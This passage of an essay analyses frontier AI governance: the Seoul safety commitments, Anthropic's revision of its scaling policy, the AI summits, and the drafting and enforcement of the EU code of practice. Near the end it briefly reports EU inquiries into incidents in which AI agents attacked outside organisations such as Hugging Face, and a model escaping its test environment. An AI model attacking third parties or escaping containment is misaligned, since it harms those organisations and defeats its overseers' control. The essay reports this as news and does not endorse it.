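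The pledge depends on thresholds that each company chooses. Companies should define them with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to approve the result. A company that cannot make a model safe enough can keep its pledge by shelving the model or by raising the threshold. But it would have to raise the threshold publicly, because companies must also explain how they decided on their thresholds.

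Under another clause, the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs of the text "may evolve" because the science is still developing, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. The pledge not to deploy is in the fourth paragraph, so a company can argue that it may revise the pledge too. One could reply that the clause lets a company change only how it keeps the pledge. No court, committee or secretariat is responsible for settling the question.

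### Who wrote the text, and who was missing

It is unclear who controlled the drafting of the commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them, and Velasco and colleagues write that states secured them from the companies. But AGORA classifies the text as a private company's proposal. The text names no drafter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments asked for more than they got.

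The publicly recorded signatories included the best-known American labs, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, did not sign. The commitments mention civil society, academics and the public only in the last paragraph, where companies promise to explain how, "if at all", they involve such outsiders in assessing risks and checking compliance.

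The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed a ministerial statement that aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. China did not join them (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). Shared thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the companies' pledge, but the ministers set them only as an ambition for the next summit.

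Like a treaty, the Seoul commitments bind only those who agreed to them. But the signatories can come close to rewriting their own obligations and remaining signatories on the new terms, which a state that has joined a treaty normally cannot do.

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that covers the original 16 signatories and four companies that joined later.

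| What METR found | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Twelve out of 20 is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Companies did worse on an earlier promise. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

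METR's list is undated, but some of the gaps remained in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies were more than a year late.

Publishing a framework is a weak requirement. xAI has one, but the panel gave the company a D in that category because the framework does not link crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, although it had just withdrawn the most demanding part of its policy.

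### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy's commitments were conditional. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

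Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strongest safeguards are now in the second category, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

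Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. The policy no longer promises a pause if competitors are close and some of them can't show that they have contained the risk.

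Anthropic (2026) adds that it often cannot tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also cites slow government action and security standards that no company can meet alone.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the rewrite but came to mostly accept it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they explain that the old pledge was always conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the second widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the pledge and then using the exception would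 have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk. They prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they value the regular risk reports that the new version requires.

Their objections are serious, though. Anthropic's old pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and governments would have had reason to believe a warning that came with a costly pause. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. Under the new policy, Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and it needs an outside reviewer only under narrow conditions.

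Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. It does not have to ask for comments first, and the governments that announced the Seoul commitments have no say. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026.

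Anthropic's power to amend its policy was public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that people easily got the impression that it was binding itself permanently. Governments and the public had reason to rely on that impression, because the Seoul text contains no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. Anthropic met its duty to publish reasons for the change, and those reasons are substantial enough to debate, but the people it gave them to had no power to refuse the change.

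This bears on the first section's test of authority, whether a lab complies with a rule it dislikes. Anthropic passed a version of this test in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as its policy required, a burden it considers reasonable. It changed its rule on pausing before that rule had put it at any disadvantage. Anthropic notes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, has not yet arisen. When a company can amend a rule, outsiders will not learn whether the rule has any authority over it until compliance becomes a heavy burden, even if the company has followed the rule faithfully for years.

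Williams and Freund worried that other companies would weaken their promises without offering anything in return. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, though it does not show that they were copying Anthropic. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Any major lab could therefore prevent a pause by carrying on, which in effect recreates the veto that makes treaties so hard to agree. Nobody has said who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

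G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023, under Japan's presidency, for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary, and companies that take part report on their practices through a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms reported in the first round. Companies cannot amend the code as they can their own frameworks, but they can choose how to describe their compliance and whether to report at all.

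### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits have opened up considerably since 2023. Britain invited 27 countries, including China, and the European Union to Bletchley, and the same group was invited to Seoul. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris in February 2025, and its organisers set up working groups and a steering committee with non-governmental members. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris, but more than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the one from New Delhi in February 2026.

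Elonnai Hickok, Shashank Mohan and two co-authors, who work for a digital-rights network and an Indian university centre, took part in the New Delhi summit and were dissatisfied with it. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), they acknowledge that India did more than earlier hosts by creating working groups and expert groups, putting civil society sessions on the main programme and letting in the general public. Their own side event brought together more than 400 people. But civil society was not allowed in on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended.

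They call the result a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Much of the trouble is procedural. Nobody has set out how a working group's comments should reach the people negotiating the declaration, and nobody checks at each summit whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous one. Because the series has no secretariat and no transparent way of choosing hosts, groups with little money often cannot plan for the next meeting. Switzerland, for example, was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi.

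The declaration gives the complaint some support. According to Hickok and colleagues, it neither addresses human rights nor creates a way to track its voluntary commitments. Organisers may have ignored civil society, or governments may have heard the case for human rights and rejected it. Without a duty to reply, outsiders cannot tell which happened. The researcher from the earlier example could have spoken in New Delhi about English-only tests and never learned whether governments had considered her point.

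Hickok and colleagues ask for an equal seat for those most affected by AI, with a part in setting the agenda and making decisions, and for meetings that bring together governments, companies and civil society. They want these arrangements to last, so that access no longer depends on each host's goodwill. They are less clear about which powers the seat would include. A permanent right to speak and receive an answer would need a standing procedure and a secretariat to run it. A vote, or a part in consensus decisions, would also require a way to choose which organisations speak for the affected, and those organisations would again face serious questions about who elected them.

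### A core track and a wider track

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed almost the opposite remedy, which was to split the series into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together a core group of leading AI countries and labs to work on the governance of the most capable systems. Track 2 would let a wider set of countries discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The memo's 30 authors, led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, state that they do not all agree with every recommendation. Two of them, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and the company would be an obvious candidate for Track 1.

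Countries would qualify for the core based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal power over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the European Union. The core would choose each host from its members, and its steering committee would set the Track 1 agenda and could propose countries for Track 2. Each host would set the Track 2 agenda and still make the final decision on what its summit produces.

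The memo is inconsistent about whether labs would take part in Track 1 decisions or only observe, which determines whether a lab could stop a testing rule or only object to it. It proposes adding labs to Track 1 and says they could be observers if only countries can be members. Another passage gives them observer status without that condition. But the table of recommendations describes Track 1 as a core group of countries and major companies for discussion and "decision-making".

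The first argument for the core track is that the labs know most about their own models, so an agreement on how to test them will probably be better if the people who run the tests have checked it. The labs also control the technology, so a rule they accept can take effect before every parliament has legislated. Velasco and colleagues also argue that small groups reach agreement faster and that universal forums tend to produce diluted texts. The summits provide some support for this. The Seoul commitments came only six months after Bletchley and later informed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while far more governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to less.

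However, the comparison makes small groups look more effective than they are. The Seoul summit reached agreement quickly partly because the companies kept control of their own thresholds and so had little to resist. When ministers from the same small group tried to agree on shared thresholds, which was harder, China did not join. A core track would still need the United States and China to accept the same limits, and excluding Kenya would not make that easier.

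The objection to giving labs a place in the core is that companies would help choose the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Observer status weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because governments depend on the labs for much of what they know about frontier models. When a lab says a safeguard is impossible, it may be the only party able to check. Civil society could at least question such claims. The memo calls civil society's perspectives essential, but the recommendations give it no defined place in either track.

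The choice of countries raises a similar problem. Of the 28 participants that Britain invited to Bletchley, 13 are missing from the suggested core, including every African and Latin American country. Switzerland is also missing, and could not have hosted the 2027 summit under the proposed rules. The division of subjects makes this worse, because the core would discuss what level of risk is acceptable while everyone else discussed the benefits, even though the harm from a dangerous model would not be limited to the core countries. Brazil would be in roughly the same position as it was with the international drug standards.

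Velasco and colleagues define legitimacy as the "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority" of the summit, by which they mean perceived legitimacy, and they accept that a select group would have less of it. Their remedies include reviewing the criteria periodically and keeping in regular contact with the United Nations, whose dialogue on AI met in July 2026. They also warn that a steering committee fails if its non-governmental members are token participants. Their plan would be better if it applied that warning to Track 2 by giving its members the right to comment on Track 1 drafts and to receive a reasoned reply before the core adopts anything. This would take some time, but it would not give any new participant a veto.

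### Can a company make its own rules democratic?

Labs could also provide the missing participation themselves by asking users around the world where the thresholds should lie, publishing the answers and explaining any departure from them. The last paragraph of the Seoul commitments faintly suggests this approach. A lab that did this seriously would explain its decisions more fully, and to more people, than many governments do. While governments are slow to legislate, this seems better for the public than no consultation or explanation.

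The company would still decide whom to ask, what to ask and whether to stop asking. Abiri's objection to Meta's Oversight Board applies here too, because consultation would not show why the company should set the thresholds at all. Anthropic's outside reviewers have the limited power typical of such arrangements. When the policy requires a review, they see a nearly complete risk report and publish their disagreements with it, but they cannot block a model. The Future of Life Institute's panel wants OpenAI's leadership to lose its ability to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

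A company could give up more than this. Anthropic, for example, now only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it weakens its safety policy, but it could require the Trust's consent. That would make its promises more credible, since the people who gain from breaking a rule could no longer change it alone. The promises still would not be democratic, because the public can't choose or remove the trustees. Giving elected users a vote would be more democratic, but users are only some of the people a frontier model affects, and shareholders or a court might still undo the arrangement.

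Anthropic seems to accept this limit. It suggests in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Even if a company argues for such a body and promises to obey it, the company cannot give it authority over competitors, and Anthropic's reasoning implies that the promise may not last without that authority.

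### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed what the White House calls an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, September 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

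The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of them had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord adds no new developers. It also has a narrower base than the Seoul commitments, which two governments announced at an international summit and companies from several continents signed. The accord is between one government and companies from one country, although people everywhere use their models.

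The external auditor could still be an improvement, because the Seoul companies mostly report on themselves. Much depends on who appoints the auditor, whether the public sees the findings, and whether a company that dislikes them can change the terms of the audit. An overseer chosen by the president would be outside the companies and answer to an elected official, though only American voters elect that official. If the companies can still leave or revise the accord, the overseer could ask for their reasons, as the public could when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but could not vote on the outcome.

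## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that decline to sign it must still obey the AI Act, the 2024 law that the code spells out in detail. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to show it in some other way. By contrast, companies that decline to sign the Seoul commitments or the White House accord don't have to explain their decision to anyone.

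The code comes from a single region, but the Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Amazon, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral have all signed the code. The Act also applies to companies that have not signed. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent requests for information to AI developers, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code may also influence rules elsewhere, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that other countries often copy EU rules, although people dispute how far they will do so for AI. A user in Brazil could therefore rely on safety tests that experts designed for the EU, in a process that foreign public bodies could at most observe.

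### What Article 56 allows

EU lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act late, after such models had become popular in 2022, and left much of the detail to codes of practice. Article 56, reproduced in full in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, puts the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, in charge of overseeing their drafting. The Office may invite national authorities and all providers (the companies that develop these models and put them on the market) "to participate in the drawing-up". Civil society, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process".

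Article 56 doesn't explain the difference between participating and supporting. Neither role comes with a vote on the code, and nobody has to answer comments. MediaLaws criticises the drafters for falling short of the "involvement of all interested parties", a phrase it attributes to Article 56 but which does not appear there. Under the actual wording, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, are to aim for codes that take "due account" of the needs and interests of everyone concerned, including affected persons. Others can take account of those interests on their behalf. This standard is closer to Habermas's view than to that of the stakeholder theorists, but it lacks the duty to give reasons that makes his view demanding.

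The code was due by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself through an implementing act, which a committee of member states votes on first.

### Thirteen authors

The European AI Office first planned to draft the code behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure, according to Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited charities, copyright holders and academics, as well as providers, to "participate in the drawing-up" of the code. This went further than the law required, since Article 56 uses those words only for providers and national authorities. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off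 Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess the risks of the most capable models, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how companies should manage them internally. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, including some who worked in the United States, Canada and Britain.

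These 13 people held the drafting power. With support from the AI Office, they wrote three drafts, published on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each draft, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the working groups met online and participants had two weeks to comment in writing. According to MediaLaws, each group had about 300 members, and only ten, selected in advance, could speak at a meeting. The others could answer polls, submit questions and fill in a questionnaire. The researcher from the digital-rights charity could have submitted her four pages on English-only tests after each draft, but she would have had no right to a reply.

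Providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs, which the European Commission justified by calling providers the main addressees of the code. The workshops began on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The Commission held them under Chatham House rules, which allow people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it, and promised minutes to everyone in the plenary.

The third draft drew so much criticism that work paused for further consultations with providers. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline.

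| Who | Part in the discussion | Power over the text | Power over adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | Led working groups and provider workshops | Wrote every draft | None |
| Model providers | Plenary, working groups and their own workshops | Could comment | Each could refuse to sign |
| Civil society, academics and other companies | Plenary and working groups, plus one late workshop for civil society | Could comment | None |
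| Member states | Met the chairs through the AI Board | Could comment | Assessed the final text through the Board |
| Commission and its AI Office | Ran the process and chose the chairs | Supported the drafting | Assessed the final text and could replace an inadequate code with its own rules |

The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, and the AI Board also found the code adequate. Both had little room to refuse, because the Act's obligations for providers took effect the next day and a rejection would have left companies without a code. The Commission accepted, for example, the code's lack of performance indicators, which Article 56 asks for "as appropriate", and only encouraged companies to develop some later.

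The opinion also found that the code took due account of affected people. It cited provisions such as copyright rules that weighed rightsholders' interests against what providers could manage, and a duty to consider effects on vulnerable groups. MediaLaws objects that the opinion largely avoided complaints about how the drafting was run. On a strict reading, the Commission did what Article 56 requires, and the objection is better directed at the article itself, which covers people's interests rather than their access to the drafting.

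### Who was outnumbered?

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl made the remark public in their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*. Two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini had made a similar complaint in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They pointed out that providers were only about 4 per cent of participants, although Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drafting the code, while groups such as civil society may "support" the process. They also argued that providers know best how the technology works and that the drafters should not treat all views as equal.

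Civil society groups concluded that they were the ones outnumbered in this process. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from EPD, a European network that supports democracy, puts them at 11 per cent of participants and industry of all kinds at nearly half.

These figures do not match Caroli's. She reports that individual experts and academics made up more than two thirds of the opening plenary, other industry 21 per cent and providers 4 per cent, which leaves less than 8 per cent for everyone else. One count may include individuals while the other covers only organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders applied and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The providers' share also depends on which total is used. The list for their workshops seems to have included just over 30 companies, about 3 per cent of 1,000 participants but 8 per cent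 of 400 organisations.

A participant's influence depended on what they could do in meetings, so better counting would not settle the argument. Numbers mattered most at the working group meetings, where people submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Google had a point here, because a question that interested only model developers was unlikely to get many votes. But Google could raise the same question directly with the people writing the text, in a workshop of about 30 companies. Civil society participants could not unmute themselves in their meetings, and according to a member of the rights organisation Article 19, they could react to other speakers only with emojis.

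Participants also benefit from being numerous only if they can find one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process. In some rounds, the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had received the document they were meant to speak about.

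The lawyers' point about expertise is a fair reason to consult providers closely, since only they can say what a test costs or whether it works on their models. It is a weaker reason to give them more say over which harms to test for, because a children's charity, for example, may well know more than a lab about how abusers use generated images.

### How discrimination became an optional risk

One of the longest disputes over the code was about which harms to test for. The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, pose such risk. The code had to specify which risks counted as systemic.

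The first draft contained a short classification of risks and asked participants how to treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The second draft required providers to look for systemic risks, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, while "additional risks for consideration" were optional. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still among the compulsory risks. Google and Microsoft then sent confidential papers to member states asking the drafters to make it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers and found that the two companies had used identical words to make the request.

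The third draft did what they asked. It listed discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights in an optional appendix, along with child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A provider would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and the provider would largely decide whether those conditions were met.

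The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the lobbying worked. The chairs may have had their own reasons, and they published an explanation alongside the draft. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from the children's charity 5Rights Foundation and more than a dozen other signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council, answered three arguments for the change.

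| Argument for making these risks optional | Reply in the joint letter |
|---|---|
| Compliance will be easier if the code follows safety frameworks that many companies already use | All but one of those frameworks fail to deal seriously with human rights or child abuse material |
| These risks arise when another company builds a model into a product, so that company should handle them | The Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout, whatever duties others have, and the way they train a model affects these risks |
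| A systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities | The Act's definition is broader, as lawmakers who negotiated it confirmed in a letter of their own |

The first reply is the strongest. The frameworks are the kind that companies promised at Seoul and wrote for themselves. If the code copied their gaps, the companies' earlier choices would determine what the law required of them. The second argument is stronger in some cases than in others. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, but a model that produces abuse images does so wherever it runs. On the third, the lawmakers' letter matters politically, but a court would interpret the text they passed rather than what they remember meaning by it.

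This exchange came closer to deliberation than most of the process did. The chairs gave their reasons in public, and their critics answered each one. But the chairs did not have to answer the letter.

The final text was a compromise. Providers of the most capable models must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they decide for themselves which of these count as systemic. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. EPD welcomed the mentions of "harmful manipulation" and "democratic processes" but found them too vague, because the code lists no concrete threats to elections.

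Even the lawmakers who had defended fundamental rights were divided over the code, and some both praised and criticised it. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said these lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But he also joined several colleagues in a letter to the Commission complaining that late changes had removed public transparency measures and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

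The EU's lawmakers later did much more about abuse images than the chairs had. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The joint letter had instead asked for a duty on model providers to investigate the risk, and nothing shows that it led to the ban. Still, legislators could vote for a ban, while the letter's signatories could only ask the chairs to reconsider.

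### Did companies get privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. They cited the provider workshops and reported that participants never received the minutes the AI Office had promised. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to the Article 19 representative, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. One representative worried that their presence allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the result.

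In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes a Commission spokesperson who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim about the same channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which lists provider workshops in addition to the plenary. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, one of the signatories of the joint letter, offered a better defence. He told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access in return. That would justify separate workshops, but not withholding the minutes.

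The lobbying papers are stronger evidence than the claim about the minutes, because anyone can compare their wording with the drafts, while the claim about the minutes rests on unnamed sources. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) later alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Neither writer is neutral, since Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had signed the joint letter. But the members of Parliament made a similar allegation in July, and together these accounts deserve a better answer than a general denial.

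The campaigners and the lawyers who defended the providers both worried about the outside consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The lawyers warned that it would be a problem if consultants screened stakeholders' comments in advance and drew conclusions from them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants did review or summarise written comments for the drafters. The investigation also found that all three consulting firms had business ties to model providers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But even an impartial summary gives its author some influence, because summarising 1,000 people's comments means leaving most of them out.

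The companies' greatest source of influence was probably their ability to refuse to sign the code. Nobody could adopt it on their behalf, and an unidentified civil society representative said that it would be "a joke" if they all refused. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before there was a final text. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission gave this threat too much weight by treating big companies' signatures as the measure of success. They say the Commission could have approved the code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" in the EU even if no company signed.

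### The objection that the code asks too much

Lawyers also criticized the draft for demanding too much. Martin Ebers argues in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft imposed duties that the Act does not contain. It required providers of the most capable models to have outside evaluators assess systemic risks before release, but he reads the Act as requiring only adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The draft also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data gathered by others came from web crawlers that respect robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid.

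Ebers objects that 13 experts should not be able to extend an Act agreed by elected lawmakers, though he does not claim that these measures are unreasonable. If the Commission approved the code through an implementing act, companies that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act. EU courts would then probably treat the code as part of EU law, as they already do with harmonised standards, the technical standards that may eventually replace it. But implementing acts are not allowed to add to the law they implement. He also complains that only the few sentences of Article 56 governed how the code was drafted, while a regulation governs how Europe's standards bodies work.

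The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a step that the Commission did not take when it assessed the code. The Commission judged the code adequate and left it voluntary, so a company that finds the text excessive can rely on the Act instead. Article 56 also says that codes should cover "at least" the Act's obligations, which suggests that they may contain more. Ebers also overstates the drafters' isolation when he writes that member states had no oversight and Parliament had no input. The Commission's timetable includes several meetings with the AI Board and a session with Parliament in December 2024, although briefing these bodies is not the same as giving them a say in the code.

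His worry still applies, though less strongly. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code also informs the Commission's assessment of companies that have not signed it and comply in their own way. Such a company can reject the code's methods, but it has to defend its alternative to officials who have the code in mind. So whether the code explains the law or adds to it matters to everyone the law covers.

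Ebers and the campaign groups want opposite changes to the text, but their complaints about procedure overlap. The drafters could accept Google's position on discrimination and add outside evaluators in the same draft because no rule specified how much weight to give each comment or when they had to explain a choice. A duty to publish a reason for each major change would have helped both sides. It would have shown whether the drafters moved discrimination to the appendix because of lobbying or a legal argument, and required them to say where the Act mentions outside evaluators.

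### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, with no explanation for the decrease. It also mentioned xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter and must comply with the transparency and copyright rules by other means.

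Meta did not sign the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said its "over-reach" would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Google signed but warned that the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI. Zhipu AI signed at Seoul but is not on the code's list of signatories, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes it easier for a company to predict what officials will ask. This gives companies a reason to sign a text they dislike, so their signatures are only modest evidence that they regard the code as legitimate. Chatham House similarly concludes from the list of signatories that technology companies complain about EU rules but mostly try to comply anyway.

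### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules on general-purpose models applied without penalties for their first year, until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply.

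The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about security, the monitoring of models after release and independent outside evaluations. Ebers had accused the code's drafters of going beyond the Act on outside evaluations. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law, but false or incomplete answers can lead to fines. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

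Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny. In October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had asked two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts doubt whether the Act covers models still under test. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may contest that interpretation. Officials and possibly judges will decide the question, not the companies that signed the code or the thousand participants who commented on it.

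### Who interprets the code now

The code's wording seems not to have changed since July 2025. The Commission said in its assessment that the text could be adapted later, according to Digital Policy Alert, but in September 2026 it was still offering the original version and mentioned no revision. The code's requirements have nevertheless become more definite. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. It analysed the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with a statute, and turned the result into a checklist.

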